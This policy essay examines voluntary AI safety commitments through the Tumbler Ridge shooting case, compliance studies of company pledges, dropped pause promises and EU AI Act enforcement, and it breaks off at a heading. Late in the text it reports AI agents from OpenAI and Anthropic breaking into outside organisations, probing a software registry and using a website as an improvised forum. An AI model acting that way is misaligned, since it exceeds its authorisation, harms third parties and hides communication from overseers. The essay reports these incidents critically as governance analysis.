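Over several days in June 2025, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell Canadian police. Some were in favour, but management decided against it, and OpenAI only banned the account.

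OpenAI had a rule for when to refer a user to the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that the reviewers had looked for "credible and imminent planning" of violence and had not found enough to justify a referral. But the people now suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

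She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

On 10 February 2026, the attacker shot people at her home and at the local secondary school, then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, after the attack. The public learned of the earlier ban about ten days later from press reports such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

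Nobody knows whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has said that it might have. The police would have had eight months to act, though perhaps with little evidence to act on. The authorities are still investigating other possible failures, including in mental health care and in how the attacker got weapons. But a reporting rule can be bad even if a better one would not have saved anyone in this case.

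### OpenAI's undertakings to Canada

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February. Ministers complained afterwards that the company had brought no concrete proposals, according to Global News' *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026). Sean Fraser, the justice minister, warned that the government would change OpenAI's practices itself if the company did not do so very quickly.

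O'Leary's letter followed two days after the meeting. In it OpenAI undertook to:

- keep strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police, together with the Canadian government and experts
- set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police
- direct users in distress to help in their own country or region
- get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems

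O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would now report the account it had banned in June 2025. Under the newer criteria, a user may count as an imminent risk even without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. This is close to an admission that the old rule was too strict.

O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria "several months ago", so at least some of the work came before the shooting. If OpenAI was already using the new criteria by then, reviewing old bans might have brought this account to police attention in time. Solomon soon asked for such a review. Osman (2026) reported on 5 March, in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, that Solomon wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the RCMP should see it.

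That spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The Government of British Columbia (2026) complained that Altman's and O'Leary's commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected.

The four undertakings are voluntary and, like the promises in the Paris Call, some are easier to check than others. It is easy to check whether the RCMP has a direct contact at OpenAI, but much harder to check whether the company has "strengthened" its criteria, because the letter contains no measure of strength and no provision for anyone outside the company to judge.

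Still, the ministers got written commitments far faster than they could have passed a law. The company arrived in Ottawa on a Tuesday with nothing concrete and had put four promises in writing by Thursday. But the ministers got those promises by threatening to legislate, and that threat is not very convincing from a government known to prefer voluntary arrangements.

### The lawsuits

Families of the victims brought seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in northern California. In early September, Chiang (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that staff and students of the school were filing 30 more. Eby blamed the company for the new cases and called its withdrawal from mediation inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia filed its own suit later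 that month, and the local school district has also sued. By November there were 41 lawsuits, most or all of them accusing OpenAI of failing to warn the police.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada. In a motion quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company said the shooting involved British Columbia's policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families might recover little more than funeral costs.

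In November OpenAI went further and argued that it had no duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff had relied on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, arguing that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). They also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games.

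Altman's apology is consistent with this defence, since a company can regret not calling the police and still deny that any law required it to. But together they show how little a voluntary standard offers someone harmed by a lapse. OpenAI has promised the Canadian government that it would now report such a user, but if its lawyers are right, it could withdraw that promise at any time without breaching any duty to the people at risk.

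By early December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had not decided whether the cases could go ahead, but she had ruled on the chat logs, which OpenAI wanted kept secret. The company had also refused to share them with the government of British Columbia, as Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, complained in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). On 3 December Corley ordered the logs released on 8 December, with narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons withheld for now. The litigation has therefore opened records to the public that the provincial government could not get by asking.

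In her ruling, Corley also described ChatGPT's own responses as a central issue, because the user had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Public debate has mostly been about OpenAI not calling the police. If the logs contain encouragement from the chatbot, better reporting to the police would address only part of the complaint.

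### The argument for a legal duty

Giansante gives the fullest version of the argument against self-regulation in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. The Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a legal clinic at the University of Ottawa, published it on its website in May 2026, but the views are the author's and not necessarily the clinic's.

Giansante points out that no Canadian law specified what OpenAI had to do once its system had detected a possible danger. The company therefore chose its own threshold, decided whether the messages met it, and faced no set penalty if it judged wrongly. By contrast, banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. Without similar duties, she argues, a company's incentives will "continue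 to favour inaction". She noted that three months after its letter, OpenAI had still not provided a plan for meeting its goals.

She also rejects local business groups' proposal to ban AI tools for children under 16. Such a ban would not settle what a company must do when its system detects alarming behaviour, whatever the user's age.

Of the three parts of enforcement, checking worked fairly well at first. Software picked out one account among hundreds of millions of users, and people read what it had found. The trouble came with judging, which was left to the company itself, and the company had an interest in its users' privacy and in not becoming known for reporting them. The Paris Call has the same weakness where it lets developers support outside testing only when "appropriate".

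OpenAI applied an internal rule, and by its own account applied it correctly. The public hardly knew the rule existed. OpenAI's blog post about referring threatening users to the police attracted wide notice only in late August 2025, two months after the ban. The case shows that a company left to write its own rule may write one that it later finds indefensible. It doesn't show that companies break their voluntary commitments, because OpenAI had made no relevant public commitment.

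Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* described the anger of users who learned from that blog post that OpenAI was scanning their conversations and might call the police. Six months later, people were angry that OpenAI had not called the police. A company under such pressure will tend to respond to whichever complaint is loudest at the time. A legislature would face the same two groups, but it would have to hear both before setting the rule, and voters could remove its members if they disliked the result.

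A legal duty would not have been enough by itself. If Parliament had copied OpenAI's threshold of credible and imminent planning into a statute, the reviewers could lawfully have made the same decision. Giansante's comparison with banks works because banks must report mere suspicion, which is a much lower threshold. A lower threshold for chatbots would mean more police visits to people who were writing a crime novel or venting their anger. That might be worth it, but one terrible case can't settle the matter, because everybody now knows the outcome, which the reviewers did not. A fair test of their rule would also count the users who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

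### Would the Paris Call have covered the case?

Even if OpenAI and Canada had already signed the Paris Call in June 2025, its promised evaluation framework would probably not have dealt with the Tumbler Ridge case. The case involved a teenager with conventional firearms, while the Call is mainly concerned with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

The clause on incidents would not have required a report to the police either. Even if a flagged account counted as a precursor of serious harm, the signatories only recognised the value of sharing such signals. The clause is also meant for warnings about AI systems shared between governments and developers, not for tips to local police about a particular person.

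The promise about whistleblowers is the most relevant, because some employees did want to go to the authorities. A reviewer overruled by management could perhaps have used a confidential Canadian channel. But the channels are for concerns about systemic risks, and one threatening user is hardly a systemic risk. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers also worked mostly in California, so Canada could have received their reports but done little to protect them from dismissal.

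If OpenAI knew that ChatGPT handled troubled young users badly, the developers' promise to disclose known risks would arguably have required it to say so. Parents and schools might have found the disclosure useful, but it would not have drawn anyone's attention to this user.

The remaining clause is a promise to comply strictly with the safety standards of national authorities. If Canada had recognised a standard for what chatbot companies must do about threats of violence, OpenAI would have promised to follow it under Canadian oversight. Canada had no such standard in June 2025, so the clause could have helped only if Ottawa had first recognised one, which critics accuse it of neglecting to do.

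The speaker in the Global News summary was therefore right to use Tumbler Ridge as a warning about voluntary standards in general. The example works less well as a criticism of the Paris Call, because even with inspectors and heavy fines, the Call would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025.

### Is reporting users a form of regulation?

Some critics of OpenAI think its promises to Canada were a step in the wrong direction. One of them, Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia. In March 2026, after Altman had met both Solomon and Eby, he argued in *The Conversation*, a site where academics write for the public, that the promises amount to surveillance and not regulation (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety pledges in the wake of Tumbler Ridge aren’t AI regulation*).

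Regulation constrains what a company does with its product, for example by requiring tests of how a chatbot responds to a user in crisis. A promise to report more users to the police instead constrains users, because the company reads more of their conversations and passes more of them on, and it may leave the product unchanged. This objection looks stronger than it did in March because the judge in California now treats ChatGPT's own responses as a central issue.

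In an article published a few days later in The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, Bélisle-Pipon's other argument was that OpenAI was volunteering concessions to head off binding legislation. On this argument, Canada had unusual leverage at the time because every party agreed that something had to change. If Ottawa accepted the promises as sufficient, self-regulation would become the baseline, and other companies would cite the arrangement as a precedent. The article also accuses OpenAI of supporting "broad norms with no immediate legal force" while resisting specific domestic duties. The article appeared eight months before the company signed the Paris Call, but a critic could make the same accusation about the Call.

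But the charge of surveillance also applies to the legal duty that Giansante wants. A law that makes companies report dangerous users also makes them look for such users, and would take away their freedom to err on the side of privacy. Soon after the shooting, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, proposed first requiring companies to disclose their full safety policies, including their standard for doing more than banning a user, and to publish each year how often they give information to the police (Geist, 2026). If the standards then proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones that balance safety against privacy.

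Geist's plan seems the better starting point. It would place a binding duty on the company without requiring it to read more conversations than it already does. It would also produce figures on how often companies flag and report their users. Parliament would otherwise have to guess at the right threshold. But the plan would take time, and a company with a poor rule could keep using that rule until the first figures came out.

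### What Canada did next

When the shooting happened, Canada had a 2023 voluntary code for generative AI but no binding federal AI statute. The government had proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have required companies to monitor their systems for misuse and take proactive measures against harm, but the bill died in Parliament in 2025, ahead of the federal election. Federal privacy law allowed companies to disclose personal information to the authorities when there was a risk of significant harm but, as Global News pointed out, did not require them to.

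Mark Carney's government, which took office in 2025, was wary of new rules. Solomon said in a speech that year that Ottawa would avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", and the government stressed the economic benefits of adopting AI quickly. After the shooting, Carney promised to explore anything that could prevent another tragedy like it "to the full lengths of the law".

The results came in June 2026, when the government released an AI strategy, a long-awaited privacy bill and an online safety bill, C-34, within two weeks (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). The strategy can be criticised for lacking enforcement, as the Paris Call is, because it describes what the government intends to do and a company that ignores it breaks no law. The two bills could change that, but the privacy bill was probably still before Parliament in early December,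 since large Canadian bills rarely pass within six months.

Bill C-34 is more closely connected to Tumbler Ridge. Most of the debate has been about its plan to keep children under 16 off social media, but the bill also covers chatbots. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), it would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and would provide for crisis protocols in cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. A new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the rules, so an authority outside the company would have some say over how it handles a dangerous conversation, which was not the case in June 2025. Sharma, then still British Columbia's attorney general, said the legislation couldn't come soon enough, although it fell short of what her province had wanted.

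Whether the bill would have changed OpenAI's decision depends on what the protocols must contain, especially on when a company must call the police. Much of that kind of detail is still undecided. In *Regulator First, Rules Later*, Geist (2026) counted roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet or to a commission that does not exist yet. When the House of Commons began debating the bill on 21 October, Marc Miller, the minister responsible, defended this approach, arguing that Canada needed a regulator in place to draw up the guidelines. Another MP argued that settling every issue in the text would have produced a 1,500-page bill, a claim Geist (2026) found implausible in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*

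Leaving technical details to a regulator is normal, and Parliament could hardly write a good threshold for chatbot conversations into a statute. But the commission might adopt the companies' existing thresholds because nobody else has experience with them, in which case the companies would in effect have written their own binding duty.

Privacy will also limit what the commission can demand. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official review of the bill's effect on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search and freedom of expression among the main rights the bill affects.

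The bill reached the House of Commons heritage committee in the autumn, and hearings began in November. Miller supported it there, citing Tumbler Ridge as an example of the real-world consequences of online hate. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) described the choice as between public regulation that prevents harm and lawsuits by parents whose children are "already dead or damaged". By 5 December the committee had not finished with the bill, so the families of Tumbler Ridge were still relying on the lawsuits.

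Bill C-34 won't give the Paris Call much more force in Canada, even if Parliament passes it. The bill is about harm to people who use social media and chatbots, and it does not appear to require anyone to test frontier models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. The government has so far relied on promises to address the dangers that most worry the Paris signatories, though it is moving towards binding rules on the kind of harm Canada has suffered.

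The government argues that it is leading in another way. In September, when the heads of some of the largest AI companies were calling for action on safety and Donald Trump was opposing it, Solomon insisted that Canada was working "alongside" its partners. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* reports that he claimed a "very leading" role for the country because it was investing $150 million in Yoshua Bengio's efforts to build safer AI. If Bengio succeeds, the money may do more good than many regulations. But companies would be free to ignore the results, and Bengio himself was among the scientists who called for an international regulator.

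## Have AI companies kept earlier voluntary promises?

Several of the companies that signed the Paris Call had made similar promises before, to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. They have kept some of those earlier promises. Most companies published the safety documents they had promised, but Mistral AI still had not done so two years after Seoul. The record is worst on the promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous, because leading developers have weakened or dropped that promise.

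### The promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments ranged from red-teaming to research on society's greatest challenges. Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase in the text, such as having an "insider threat detection program". A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the phrase describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using material from before the end of 2024. They agreed on about three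 quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, but had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that joined in September. Four of the 16 later signed the Paris Call: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft (73.3%) and Cohere (about 43%).

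The averages for each commitment vary much more:

| Commitment | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
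| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger on the list |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
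| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The last figure needs a correction, because the paper gives it as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company. The score table credits Palantir with all three points for protecting weights, while the text lists it among the 11 companies with none. The text also says that no company got full marks, so 17% is probably right. Removing Palantir's three points would lower the overall average only to 52.7%. (The abstracts of the conference version and an earlier workshop version put it at 54% and 52%.)

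A more serious limit is that the scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and sensibly not disclose how, so the low score for security is weak evidence of poor security. Some scores may also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

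The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Google, for example, would presumably have tested its models anyway. To make this easier to judge, Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they had done to keep it. The Paris signatories did not promise such a report.

OpenAI, the best performer in the study, did not earn the point for reporting limitations. The researchers required limitations specific to the model, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes was not enough. In the Paris Call, developers commit to disclose the limitations of their models, but the Call does not require these disclosures to be specific to each model.

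Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI, also from 2023, covers areas including accountability, safety, fairness, human oversight and robustness. Wang and colleagues describe the code but did not score its signatories, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of it. The Canadian government therefore relied on companies' promises for almost three years without good public evidence of whether they were keeping them.

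### The Seoul promise and its deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached one. In the most extreme case, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

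This is firmer than anything in the Paris Call. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the text allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

Four more companies joined, bringing the total to 20. By March 2025, about a month after the deadline, 12 had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models. Several of the 12 published theirs in the week of the summit. xAI had only a draft, and the version it was using in 2026 dates from August 2025, six months after the deadline.

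Six companies had published no framework: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, was harsher, concluding in February 2025 that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to keep every part of the promise. Meta had published a framework, so the two groups evidently applied different tests. METR counted documents, and the Midas Project also judged their contents.

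*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories still had not kept their promise in November 2025, including all three Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not published a framework.

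Mistral, a French company, signed the Paris Call in November 2026. The Call builds on the Seoul commitments. In June, almost 16 months after the deadline, Mistral had still not kept the central Seoul commitment, yet the French government accepted its signature. Requiring signatories to keep their old promises before making new ones would have been an easy form of enforcement.

Mistral has complained that the index penalises open models. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it said its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies. This may be a fair objection to Mistral's grade, which was the lowest of the nine, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, since Meta and Nvidia both published one while releasing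 open-weight models.

Even so, the Seoul promise is the clearest case of a voluntary commitment that changed what companies did. METR's first survey of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. Seven months later there were 12. Some companies might have written one anyway, but the rush around the deadline suggests that the promise was a major reason for the increase.

### Are the frameworks any good?

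*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%. The researchers work for SaferAI, which later signed the Paris Call.

They also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them. This is worse than a low score, because a company can hardly fail to meet a vague framework, whereas outsiders could at least see it fail to meet a weak but precise one.

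Some frameworks also lack parts of what the companies promised in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the 12, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had none of these. The Seoul text allows other kinds of thresholds, so this doesn't prove that Cohere broke its promise to set them. But Cohere also promised to stop in the extreme case, which is hard to reconcile with a framework that has no conditions for halting development or deployment.

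There is less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says this is often unclear, and names Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as having promised to let outsiders check. The Future of Life Institute lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's listing, at least, is based on the company's own answer to a survey, and the institute warns that it can't independently verify what companies say about themselves.

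### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

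On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contains this commitment, which is the change CeSIA complained about. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

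The argument has some merit, because if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, a pause that merely gives them the lead could make things worse. But Anthropic had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic seems to have bet that others would follow its example or that governments would make them, and it dropped the promise when neither happened. Signatories of the Paris Call could drop their commitments for the same reason, since Google and Meta have not signed it.

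The new policy is stricter in other ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and external review. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic will also commission an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. This review won't assess whether the company's decisions were safe. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its rivals pose a greater risk, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve. Anthropic has therefore weakened its promises about dangerous models but made it easier to check how it reaches decisions about them.

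Anthropic arguably kept to the letter of the Seoul commitments, because it gave public reasons for the change. It had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, and it publishes marked-up copies of later versions showing what changed. But if a public explanation is enough to release a company from its promise to stop, the promise offers very little protection in the situation it was meant for.

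The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. Meta said in its earlier framework, which METR quotes, that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Meta replaced that framework in April 2026, and the institute's reviewers judged that Meta had retreated.

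The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios notes that several of its seven reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. This is a good reason to treat the grades with caution, but it matters less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

Counting broken promises will make the record look better than it is, because a company that rewrites its promise before a model reaches the threshold never breaks it. The White House study has a similar limitation: it scored companies only once, so it could not show whether they later backed away.

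### Do companies keep only the promises that pay?

Companies may have kept the promises that also serve their business. Wang and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. They attribute the perfect score for reporting capabilities to market forces, and suspect that the July 2023 signatories did better because the commitments suited how they already worked. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which is also advertising, but only five published safety evaluations, which can be embarrassing. A leading company could lose its position by pausing development, and the pledges to do so have not lasted.

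Other results fit this explanation less well. Half of the companies scored zero on paying outsiders to report flaws, although this is cheap compared with the damage an undiscovered flaw can do. They have no reason to keep such a scheme secret, since it works only if people know about it. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest score of all, even though weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets and it has a strong commercial reason to protect them. The companies may well be protecting their weights without saying so, in which case the explanation is right and the score is misleading, but the study can't show whether they are.

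The explanation is also too easy to stretch. Almost any kept promise could be called good for business, because a good reputation helps a company sell its products and hire staff. The Seoul frameworks, for example, brought in no revenue, but being named as late would have been unpleasant.

Some companies may have scored low for reasons unrelated to their motives. Several that signed at the White House largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The members had more relevant work to report and probably more staff to report it, and the Forum publishes guidance on how to meet such commitments. The Paris Call also uses the same text for very different companies.

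Cost and visibility together explain which promises companies kept better than business interest alone does. A safety framework costs little to write, and after February 2025 anyone could see which companies had not published one. The deadline put pressure on companies, much as ministers did on OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A pause is expensive, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a model has reached the point where the company promised to stop. Mistral is the obvious exception, since it ignored a promise that was cheap to keep and easy to check. The Paris signatories set no dates, which makes their promises harder to check, because neither METR nor the Midas Project will have a deadline after which to list the companies that are late.

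Voluntary promises can also influence policy after companies lose interest in them. In 2024, several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that such commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies. This has since happened with the safety frameworks, which GovAI says served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But the developers still write the frameworks, so a company that weakens its promises may also reduce what the law requires of it.

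## Which laws can already compel the companies that signed?

The EU and California have binding laws on frontier models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Defenders of the Paris Call can cite these laws to argue that enforcement belongs in legislation rather than in a declaration. That argument holds fairly well for disclosure and incident reporting, but not for shutdown mechanisms, which none of the three laws requires during a model's training or internal use.

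### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out that the rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

The EU AI Act generally requires providers to document their models. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models almost certainly exceed that threshold, but some smaller Paris signatories may have no model that reaches it.

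*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office can demand documents and evaluate a model with access to its source code, either itself or through independent experts. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model. If a provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

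The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3% would be more than $8 billion. Christoph gives a limit of 1% for refusing to hand over information or give access to a model, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% limit to these refusals too.

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed but Meta has not. The code is stricter than the Act on outside testing, because signatories agree to have independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model unless it is comparable to one already judged safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. Signatories must also give the AI Office a safety framework, so Mistral may have had to show regulators the kind of document it promised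 in Seoul and never published. The code is voluntary, but a company that leaves it still has to obey the Act and can expect more questions from the Commission.

The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, left these powers in place. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay affects AI in areas such as policing and elections. The Commission blamed late technical standards, but CeSIA, which criticised the delay, replied that Article 41 of the Act had allowed the Commission to adopt provisional specifications instead. That is a good objection, but the delay has little bearing on what frontier developers promised in Paris.

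### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission announced on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received one. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

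*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, which both later signed the Paris Call, because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. The OpenAI case concerns the break-in at Hugging Face, and the Anthropic case concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The AI Office can insist on better answers, but the Paris Call has no regulator with that power.

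The European Commission does not appear to have fined anyone by early December. Four months is a short time, and none of its first cases against large platforms under the Digital Services Act led to a fine within a year. The Commission also calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice", so it will probably use penalties sparingly. But its spokesman said in September that providers should "get their house in order" and that a recall was possible in extreme cases (quoted by Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

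Staffing is a more lasting problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers incidents during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the OpenAI and Anthropic cases outside the Commission's powers. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission told Soares (2026) that providers' duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation and relies on concepts such as "placing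 on the market".

The Commission's reading makes more sense as safety policy, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. But a court has to interpret the exemption as written. If the lawyers are right, the Paris promise to control models during training and internal use covers activities that the strictest of the three laws does not.

The duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" has a similar gap, because the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that the company had not reported a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The independent security researchers who revealed that incident said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, which OpenAI said it could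 not confirm. The company also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

OpenAI may have been within its rights in both cases. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face break-in but may not require one for future incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI model breaks out. Companies have less reason to stay silent than they might think, because the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

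### California and New York

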